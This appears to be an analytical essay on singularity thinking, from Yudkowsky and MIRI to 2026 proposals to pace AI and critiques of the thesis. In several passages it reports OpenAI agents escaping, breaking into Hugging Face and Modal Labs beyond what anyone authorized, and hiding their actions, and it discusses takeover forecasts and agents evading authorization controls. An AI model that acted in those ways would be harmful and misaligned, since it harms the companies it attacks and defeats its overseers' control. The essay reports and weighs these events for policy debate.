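At first Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote at about the same time as the principles, set 2010 as the target date and explained why 2005 would be better. He wanted a smarter-than-human mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophes, so he thought delay was dangerous.

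On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute wrote in its tax filings until 2006 that its main purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

The word "Friendly" reflected a change already under way in Yudkowsky's thinking. He recalled in the principles that he had once been sure a superintelligent machine would be extremely ethical, and that its ethics would take the form of kindness and love. By the time he revised the text in 2001, he still thought the machine would probably be extremely ethical, but he described the form its ethics would take as unknown. A machine might discover some ethical truth that gave human survival no special importance.

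In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky traced the change to a contingency plan for designing an AI in case there was no objective morality for it to discover. Once he took that possibility seriously, he could no longer assume that every sufficiently intelligent mind would be good. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) therefore treats benevolence as something engineers have to design. He later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

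This reversal came from the question on which Hume and Kant disagreed, whether intelligence brings good values with it. If it does, hurrying towards superintelligence saves lives, but if it doesn't, hurrying leaves less time to get the values right. No experiment prompted the reversal, since no machine of the time had goals worth studying.

### The Summits and Singularity University

From 2006 to 2012 the institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, where scientists, critics and investors discussed the idea in public. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of its main backers. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) reports that people had repeatedly asked the charity evaluator whether the institute was a good place to donate. The writer knew the institute's work only from two blogs and a conversation with its president, but he liked how seriously its supporters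 thought about doing as much good as possible.

Two years later Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, published a long critique of the institute. He argued that a machine built to maximize a supposedly friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, and that the institute had neglected a safer alternative, AI that works as a tool and has no goals of its own. He also doubted that the institute's staff were the right people for the job. Karnofsky later came to see AI risk as a major priority. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization he led, promised OpenAI $30 million, and he joined OpenAI's board.

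Kurzweil was the driving force behind Singularity University, which opened near San Francisco a few years after the first Summit. *The Singularity Wars*, a short history of these groups, says he was also active in the Singularity Institute and sat on its board. The similar names caused confusion, but the organizations never fought over the name. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit and its rights to the name to the university, and a month later the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

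MIRI then concentrated on the mathematics of alignment. At the end of 2020, it reported that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed. In 2024, it shifted its main work to campaigning publicly for a halt to the development of superintelligence, which it had set out to build quickly a little over two decades earlier.

### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Members of this circle helped DeepMind when few investors were interested in human-level AI. One of its founders, Shane Legg, won a prize from the institute's Canadian branch for his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Summit. The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that they used the event to reach Thiel, whose firm became one of DeepMind's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, also invested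 in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round.

Fear of the technology also led people to found competitors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI the next year, partly because he did not trust Google to control powerful AI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind raise money and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

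Altman had a motive for saying this, since Yudkowsky was one of his harshest critics and the compliment was also a taunt. The technical history suggests a smaller effect. A university group in Toronto made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition that popularized neural networks, and Google researchers invented the design behind modern language models in 2017. Neither advance depended on the Singularity Institute, whose own research had little to do with neural networks. Once these methods worked, the profits would have attracted companies anyway.

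The circle's influence on who builds AI is therefore well documented, unlike its influence on how soon AI arrived. Without Thiel's money, DeepMind might have found another investor or started a year or two later, and a later start would not necessarily have delayed the rest of the field by as much. The effect on competition may have been more important, because each new company started with people who thought somebody careful should be at the frontier, and each added to the pressure on the others to move faster.

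In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which a successful company makes good safety practices attractive to its competitors. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He writes that this works best for a company in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

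Mowshowitz replies, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic's racing to superintelligence leads others to race too, and that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. For leading to be worthwhile, the extra influence it brings would therefore have to outweigh the extra speed it causes, and nobody has measured either.

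Thiel has since turned against the people he once supported. Gizmodo reports that in a September 2025 lecture he described the Antichrist of the twenty-first century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

### The campaign to pace AI

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He also said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

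A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Willison quotes it. The signers worried that competing companies would automate AI research and set off progress that nobody could control. They argued that no company or country could slow down alone.

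The letter's signers worked mostly for the leading companies. A copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI staff made up about three-quarters of the signers. Both companies endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

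The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option to slow down later. The letter was a request for preparation and did not commit any company to slowing down.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the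 whole internet.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

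Amodei did not support the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He says the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, so researchers would not have known how to use the extra time. He now thinks that even another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about technical research but less convincing about politics. Governments could have used the years after 2023 to work out how to verify an international agreement, which did not require better models.

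Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Hassabis agreed with the general direction. The governments whose help Amodei needed were hostile. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

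Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that commercial racing makes it more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic, Amodei's company, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An industry-wide slowdown could help preserve its lead. A cynical leader might therefore publish the same essay as a sincere one, so what Anthropic gave up is better evidence of sincerity than the essay is.

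### Promises and actions

The table compares the main promises and proposals with what had happened by 30 November 2026, when Amodei published his second essay.

| Promise or proposal | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access at Anthropic | Six METR staff had started work there |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to improve later ones | Anthropic announced a wait of 14 days |
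| More time for safety work before Anthropic's next model | Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January |
| Common limits on the pace of AI in democratic countries | A voluntary White House accord supported outside evaluators, but there was no binding limit |
| Coordination with China | The White House had announced a hotline for reporting incidents |

The evaluators' access is a real change. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company may remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models work. Mowshowitz thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators full employee-like access, because both want to protect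 their trade secrets.

The waiting period is the measure most directly aimed at an intelligence explosion. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic chose 14 and said it might lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Any fixed wait sets a minimum generation time, so by Ord's theorem it would rule out a finite-time singularity for as long as the company kept to it. But a 14-day wait allows up to 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow up to four to six.

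The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three new internal models between July and October, or roughly one every month or two. A 14-day wait would hardly have affected that schedule, but a 90-day wait would have prevented each model from helping with the next. Researchers could still have used older models, so the longer wait would have slowed the work without stopping it.

The training delay probably cost Anthropic more. The company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, held back full internal use of another and recently paused general release of new frontier models. It did this in the month it first sold shares to the public. Anthropic moved staff to security work and says they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how serious the problems were, but finding flaws before an AI agent can exploit them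 is a concrete benefit.

OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, and it paused training of its most capable models again in late September. It paused both times because its own agents had escaped. A company might stop work after a security failure even if it had no concern about the singularity, so these pauses are weaker evidence of the idea's influence than Anthropic's waiting period, which is meant to slow recursive self-improvement.

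Anthropic has also changed a safety promise before. In its 2023 safety policy, it committed to defining the fourth level of its risk scale, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the detailed fourth-level tests. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and had defined the fourth level's capability thresholds. The policy also supports Amodei's case for a race to the top, since other leading companies published similar ones after Anthropic did, though companies can still rewrite such promises when they become inconvenient.

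Nobody has yet shown that any of this slowed AI down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Amodei made his appeal while METR was examining Anthropic and finding that its progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR's data end in October, before the training delay and the waiting period, so they show how fast Anthropic was moving when it promised to slow down, but not whether it kept the promise.

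### Is it a religion?

In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds" and complained that such fantasies distract engineers from problems like poverty and climate change. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he cites Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes in the resurrection of Jesus, as examples of smart people who believe things Horgan finds preposterous.

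The Singularitarian movement's resemblance to religion is easy to see. *The Singularitarian Principles* includes a section called "Apotheosis", about the possibility of endless life and growth for every human being. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to keep religion out of the movement by defining the singularity as a natural event that people would cause with technology. He asked anyone who identified it with Armageddon to use a different word. When someone on a mailing list suggested calling believers "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky answered, "This is not a cult," and said he had no authority over any other Singularitarian.

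Hope and fear on this scale could distort people's judgement. Someone who expects either paradise or extinction may treat every other problem as trivial, or excuse one failed forecast after another. One test is whether believers ever give up a comforting belief. Yudkowsky did when he stopped assuming that a superintelligence would be kind, which was the part of his original view closest to a promise of salvation. But few of the people whose forecasts failed concluded that the singularity itself was unlikely, which is some evidence of distorted judgement.

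In Horgan's interview, Yudkowsky replied that psychoanalysing people is no way to forecast facts about the world. The origin of a belief does not determine whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that he worked out the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its tail, and chemists accepted it because it explained their results. But origins do affect how far to trust someone's word. If a person badly wants to live forever, their confidence that a machine will soon make this possible is poor evidence. METR's measurements have less of this weakness, particularly because the team did not expect the acceleration it found.

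### The TESCREAL charge

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that a bundle of ideologies drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for these ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members, donors and ideas, and inherited some of their thinking from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They also argue that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both make the project look supremely important, while other people suffer from biased systems, exploitative work and concentrated power.

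The movements do have social links. An Extropian coined the word "Singularitarian", Yudkowsky wrote that his movement had inherited its fascination with technology from the transhumanists, and DeepMind's founders met an investor through the Summit. But the acronym covers people who want opposite things. Kurzweil looks forward to merging with machines, while Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. Gebru and Torres can correctly answer that both men treat superintelligence as the most important issue of the age, but this doesn't explain why the same beliefs lead some people to build the technology and others to campaign against it. Money and competition between companies explain much of the building without ideology.

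Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. This link to eugenics also has no bearing on whether the returns to software research are high enough for an intelligence explosion. It is more relevant to judging what would be a good outcome, because people who want to improve humanity should have to say who defines an improvement and who may refuse it.

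Gebru and Torres make a stronger argument when they object to a small group taking risks on everyone else's behalf, and this argument doesn't depend on the history of the movements. They recommend building AI for specific, well-defined tasks so that engineers can test whether it is safe. Following this advice would also make companies much less likely to start an intelligence explosion, so someone who fears superintelligence could support it too.

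Attention to extreme risks can still draw attention away from present ones. Gebru and other critics objected that the 2023 pause letter ignored existing misuse of AI in favour of hypothetical threats. The Hugging Face break-in made the distinction less clear, because it harmed a company and was also evidence that AI agents can act in ways their developers did not intend. Outside evaluators and better security would help with both kinds of risk, but research on the goals of superintelligence would do little for someone denied a loan by a faulty algorithm.

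### Have these efforts improved the odds?

Nobody can observe the probability that a singularity will go well, or compare this world with one that never had the Singularity Institute, so the available evidence is about intermediate effects. The clearest benefits are recent. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, the public has an independent estimate of how fast the company is moving, and two leading developers have shown that they can interrupt training. The main harm is that fear of unsafe AI helped create more companies that compete to build AI.

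Both effects are easy to overestimate. If AI companies would have appeared without the movement, concern about them probably would have too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became alarmed mainly by the progress of language models, after long careers outside the movement. Early thinkers still gave later researchers a head start, because there was already a literature on aligning a machine more intelligent than its makers when large companies needed it. MIRI itself judged that much of its technical work had failed, so it is uncertain how much of that literature helps with today's systems.

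When AI sped up also matters. If Amodei is right that safety researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous level, starting DeepMind early may have done limited damage to technical safety work, because researchers would still have had about as long with those models. It would mainly have given governments less time to prepare. Speeding up now would do much more harm, and slowing down would be more valuable. On that argument, what these companies do over the next few years may affect the odds more than everything the movement did before 2020.

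So far there is good evidence that the idea has changed what people do, but only weak evidence that the changes have made a good outcome more likely. Anthropic paused when its position was strong enough to withstand the delays. The company says it will extend its training delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Doing so while a rival was overtaking it would be much stronger evidence that a belief in the dangers of self-improving AI can restrain a company that profits from the technology.

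## Does the case for steering depend on a singularity?

Anthropic makes each new model wait 14 days before it may help to improve later ones, which makes sense mainly as a way to slow self-improving AI. If AI never starts improving itself rapidly, the wait achieves little. The outside evaluators and the security fixes would still be worth having, because AI agents can break into other companies' computers without an intelligence explosion. So someone who doubts the singularity thesis can reject some measures proposed in its name and still support others.

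### Three futures

| | Explosion | Steady progress | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | AI research speeds itself up, and years of progress take months | AI keeps improving at about its present rate and passes people at most work within years | AI becomes very capable but takes decades to change the economy |
| Main dangers | Loss of control; one company or state far ahead of all others | Engineered viruses, misaligned agents, sudden job losses, concentrated power | Accidents, surveillance, inequality, weakened democracy |
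| Warning | Months or less, perhaps visible only inside a company | Years, mostly visible in released models | Decades for most economic effects, much less for misuse |
| Measures that suit it best | Limits on automated AI research | More time for alignment research, medical defences, help for displaced workers | Rules for each industry, stronger institutions |

These futures can overlap. An explosion in capabilities inside AI companies might leave hospitals using much the same software for another ten years, so someone could expect the explosion and still predict slow changes in medicine.

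Nobody knows which future is coming, so a plan that works in only one of them is fragile. After METR's report on Anthropic, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz himself thinks AI that can fully automate AI research is somewhat less than 50% likely to arrive in 2027. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback when the crucial events come later.

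### If AI keeps improving at its present rate

On Noahpinion, Noah Smith argues that people worry too much about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He points out that nobody counts AI's leap in mathematics over the past three years as one. He expects AI, improving at the same steady rate, to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and thinks robotics will probably follow. In his introduction to Naam's guest post, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not an intelligence explosion happened in 2027.

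Smith also doubts that steady progress in AI would bring steady economic change. Businesses tend to adopt a technology once it is good enough to pay for itself. Suppose an AI system costs $80 to do a job that a person does for $40, and its cost halves every year. After one year the costs are equal, and after two the AI costs half as much as the person. A firm might replace all its workers within those two years, even though the technology improved no faster than before. Smith calls such episodes "little local Singularities" and cites research that found this pattern in electrification and computer-controlled machines.

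Whether these local jumps add up to a sudden change depends on their timing. If AI becomes cheaper than people in different jobs at different times over thirty years, the whole economy may change smoothly. If AI becomes cheaper in most office jobs within the same five years, millions of people could need new work at once. Smith's examples do not show which is more likely for AI.

His own observations suggest the wider effects can lag far behind. In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (July 2026), he wrote that people had built machines smarter than themselves, yet most still commuted, sat at computers and collected a paycheck much as before. Productivity growth was decent but not amazing, and there were slightly more long-distance truck drivers than a decade earlier.

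Some dangers from AI do not depend on it changing the economy first. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Smith writes that he thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing extremely dangerous viruses. A doomsday cult would need a capable enough AI system and a way to make the virus, but it would not need most businesses to have adopted AI. Steady improvement in AI's abilities could eventually provide such a system.

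Smith thinks slowing AI would be futile in an intelligence explosion but might work if progress is steady, because alignment research could catch up. Someone who doubts the singularity thesis may therefore have more reason than someone who accepts it to think a modest slowdown would help. Doubters also have less reason to hurry, because with several years of visible progress ahead, governments could try less drastic measures first and see whether they were enough.

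### If adoption takes decades

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor make the case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society through human institutions. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. They argue that even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, product development and adoption would limit how quickly AI changed the world.

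Their evidence for this begins with high-stakes decisions. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim, and found that most relied on statistical techniques decades old. Newer methods are harder to test. A tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, by which point a warning was no longer useful.

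Learning from experience can be slow too. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, needed only hours because it could play against itself and lose without hurting anyone. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but developers needed more than two decades because they could expand trials only as far as safety allowed. Much of what an AI system would need to know in an ordinary office is not written down.

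Counting users can exaggerate how far AI has spread. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. By July 2026, Smith thought most people used AI every day, but he still saw little change in employment. This fits the argument that people can have access to a technology without reorganizing work around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Smith, use electricity as an example. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear rise in productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings, jobs and training. Smith's examples concern rapid gains in a particular place once adoption is worthwhile. Both accounts can be true, since one factory may improve quickly after its owner rebuilds it, while the whole country takes decades because owners rebuild at different times.

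### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, because businesses will not give important decisions to AI systems that have failed at less important ones. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth until better measurements settled the question.

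That argument applies to systems that managers choose to trust. It applies much less well to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they went beyond what anyone had authorized. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the remedy is ordinary computer security, and they recommend giving each system only the access it needs. But the attack shows that dangerous behaviour can come before adoption, so slow adoption does not guarantee a long warning.

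They prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, to nonproliferation, their term for restricting who can build or obtain powerful AI. Examples include licences, controls on chip exports and bans on openly released models. They argue such restrictions are hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Restrictions also make society depend on a few companies. If thousands of products use the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit all of them, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

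Their alternative is to place defences where attacks happen. A request to an AI model for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can filter suspicious messages and a browser can block a fake bank website. This works well for common attacks that people can survive and learn from. It is less reassuring for a virus that could kill millions before anyone recognized it, because society may not get the chance to improve its defences afterwards.

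Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their proposals would make superintelligence harder to control. Open models and more competition disperse power, which helps if the main danger is people using AI to exploit or dominate others. But if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, spreading AI more widely creates more places where control could fail. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would be harder with open models than with competition rules, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

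### Their answers to later events

Narayanan and Kapoor have clarified their position more than they have changed it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they discuss why it is hard to find middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. They also concede that resilience matters for gradual harms as well as catastrophes, and add that their title would ideally have been "AI as Technology".

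The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that the "normal technology" view seems to allow AI to gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do over the next few decades, which would make "normal" the wrong word. Narayanan answered a similar complaint in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* by comparing AI's effect on mental work with the effect of earlier machines on physical work. He expects changes on that scale to take decades because many things have to go right before a better model produces useful results. The disagreement is then mostly about speed and control, not about how large the changes will eventually be.

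Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers in Seoul, that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

After Anthropic published its chart of how much AI research Claude leads, Narayanan warned against treating the delegation of tasks, faster progress and an intelligence explosion as the same thing. AI already wrote nearly all the code for many software teams, yet they still needed programmers and released products only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the hard-to-define work between tasks.

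Narayanan welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people chances to notice mistakes. He says it would disappear with "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people. He thinks regulating full RSI is more important and more practical than limiting computing power. So although Narayanan is a leading critic of the superintelligence view and does not think full RSI is close, he supports attention to the process that the singularity thesis depends on.

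### Should attention and money go elsewhere?

Thorstad draws practical conclusions from his doubts about the thesis. Windfall clauses, for example, would still be important but less urgent if nobody expected one company to earn a large share of the world's income soon. Someone hoping that a superintelligence will revive them would have less reason to pay for cryonic freezing, because a longer wait makes it more likely that the storage company will go out of business first.

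He is more concerned about the effect on charity, arguing that the thesis helped move donations from global health and development to preventing AI catastrophes. According to the show notes of Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, the amount is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and he would focus instead on present problems such as poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

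Other arguments for preparing do not depend on the singularity thesis. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for instance, describes how AI systems might gain power through hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad commends such work but says it faces three difficulties that the older argument avoided.

Slower progress gives others time to stop any one system from dominating, as he argued against Bostrom. If AI is less powerful, someone has to explain how it could destroy humanity or permanently limit its future. Thorstad notes that even deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. If the danger is distant, the case for waiting is stronger, because safety work done now may not suit later systems and later generations will probably be richer.

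The objection about distance is somewhat weaker than when Thorstad's paper came out in 2024. Researchers can now study agents that coordinate, hack and try to hide what they have done, so their work involves less guesswork about the technology. The objection about power is still strong. Breaking into a company takes far less power than ending civilization, and people who warn of extinction should explain the steps in between.

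Doubting the thesis should reduce spending on preventing AI catastrophes, but not necessarily to zero. As an invented example, suppose an explosion has a 10% chance of happening and would cause a catastrophe in 20% of cases. Steady progress has a 60% chance and would cause a catastrophe in 2% of cases, and slow adoption would cause none. The total risk is then 3.2%. Someone who came to think an explosion impossible and moved its 10% to steady progress would still put the risk at 1.4%. To dismiss the risk, a sceptic about explosions would also need to argue that steady progress is safe.

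Thorstad could accept this and still prefer malaria nets, whose benefits donors can measure. His argument is most persuasive against spending that makes sense only if superintelligence is very near, and weaker against work on pandemics or computer security, which also protects people from existing dangers.

### Which measures survive?

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "no regret" for policies that help however AI develops. These include early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and defences against known risks. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, take automated AI research much more seriously but reach a similar conclusion. They want the United States to act now through "low-regret" measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown.

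| Measure | Explosion | Steady progress | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better security and limits on what AI agents may do | Useful until AI can get around them | Useful | Useful |
| Incident reports and independent evaluators | Give earlier warning | Useful | Useful |
| Medical defences against new viruses | Useful if ready beforehand | Useful | Useful, including against natural pandemics |
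| Slower growth in AI capabilities | Adds time if governments can enforce it | May help alignment research catch up | Mostly delays benefits |
| Open models and more competition | May make AI much harder to control | Mixed effects | Disperse power |
| A compulsory wait between generations of self-improving AI | Slows the main danger | Little benefit | Almost no benefit |
| An immediate worldwide halt | Possibly justified | Hard to justify before trying milder measures | Unjustified |

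*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) supports the first row with a simulation. AI agents look for useful discoveries by testing ideas, and each test takes a fixed time. An agent picks the best available idea with probability *b* and otherwise guesses. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are useful, its chance of choosing a useful one is *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. When *r* is 0.1, a very intelligent agent (*b* = 0.9) has a 91% chance and an ordinary one (*b* = 0.1) has a 19% chance, so the intelligent agent makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast. Even when useful ideas are extremely rare, it is at most 9 times as fast.

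Luuk then made some steps require slow authorization. In purely digital work, this cut the intelligent agent's actual advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The agent could use its intelligence to avoid testing bad ideas, but not to shorten the wait for authorization. The result depends on assuming that a cleverer agent cannot design quicker tests or evade the authorization, and a superintelligent system might do both. Even so, limits on access are easy to try and also protect against careless people and weaker AI systems.

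The bottom two rows depend much more on an explosion. In November 2026 the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. An urgent pause would be reasonable if a few months could decide whether people kept control. If AI instead improved steadily for ten years, the same pause would delay medicines and other benefits while governments still had time to try measures with fewer drawbacks. The case for a permanent ban on superintelligence depends less on speed, because an uncontrollable system would be dangerous even if it arrived slowly.

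A conditional rule avoids much of this dispute. Governments could prohibit AI from designing, training and deploying its own successor without human approval. The rule would impose almost no burden if AI never becomes capable of this, and it would apply at the point where Narayanan fears the human bottleneck would be lost. It would still require inspectors who could tell real approval from a signature given without review.

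### Is "singularity" the right idea?

In August 2026 a friend at Stanford welcomed the historian Timothy Garton Ash to "the foothills of the singularity". In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026), he notes that people in Silicon Valley describe the expected breakthrough more prosaically as recursive self-improvement. The plainer term names something that evaluators can measure and governments can regulate, whereas nobody could write a useful law against a singularity in the sense of technology becoming too fast to understand.

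Another alternative is "transformative AI", a term Open Philanthropy adopted in 2016 for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term covers steady progress and slow adoption, and using it doesn't commit anyone to the claim that machines will redesign themselves. But it is so broad that it gives little idea of how quickly to act. Narayanan, who expects decades of change, and Mowshowitz, who fears losing control of the future in 2027, could agree that AI will be transformative.

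"Existential risk" focuses on harms that could never be undone. It includes engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so it makes people compare AI with other dangers instead of assuming AI must come first. It puts less emphasis on the benefits of success, and it leaves out serious harms that people could eventually repair, such as mass unemployment or a decade of bad government.

The word "singularity" conveys speed better than either of these terms, as well as the possibility that people will have to finish preparing before the danger is obvious. But it encourages people to think of one moment that changes everything, which can hide gradual harms and make later choices seem irrelevant. The word also has several meanings, so a chief executive who announces a singularity may mean only that his products are improving quickly.

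Those problems, along with failed predictions and comparisons with the Rapture, are probably why many researchers stopped using the term. The Singularity Institute's name change is weaker evidence of this, because the institute had sold its rights to the old name. Critics might see the move to milder terms as a retreat, and the show notes of Into AI Safety say that believers keep "backpedaling to weaker versions when challenged". Making a weaker claim is reasonable when the evidence supports no more, as long as people also give up any policy that depended on the stronger one.

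The word "singularity" came back in 2026, and it does not have to discourage action. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* uses it while arguing that the world after superhuman AI depends on choices people make now. The word works well enough as a name for the possibility that change will outpace people's ability to respond. When people are deciding what to do, "recursive self-improvement" is a more useful term for proposals about automated AI research, and most other proposals are clearer if they name the particular harm they would prevent.
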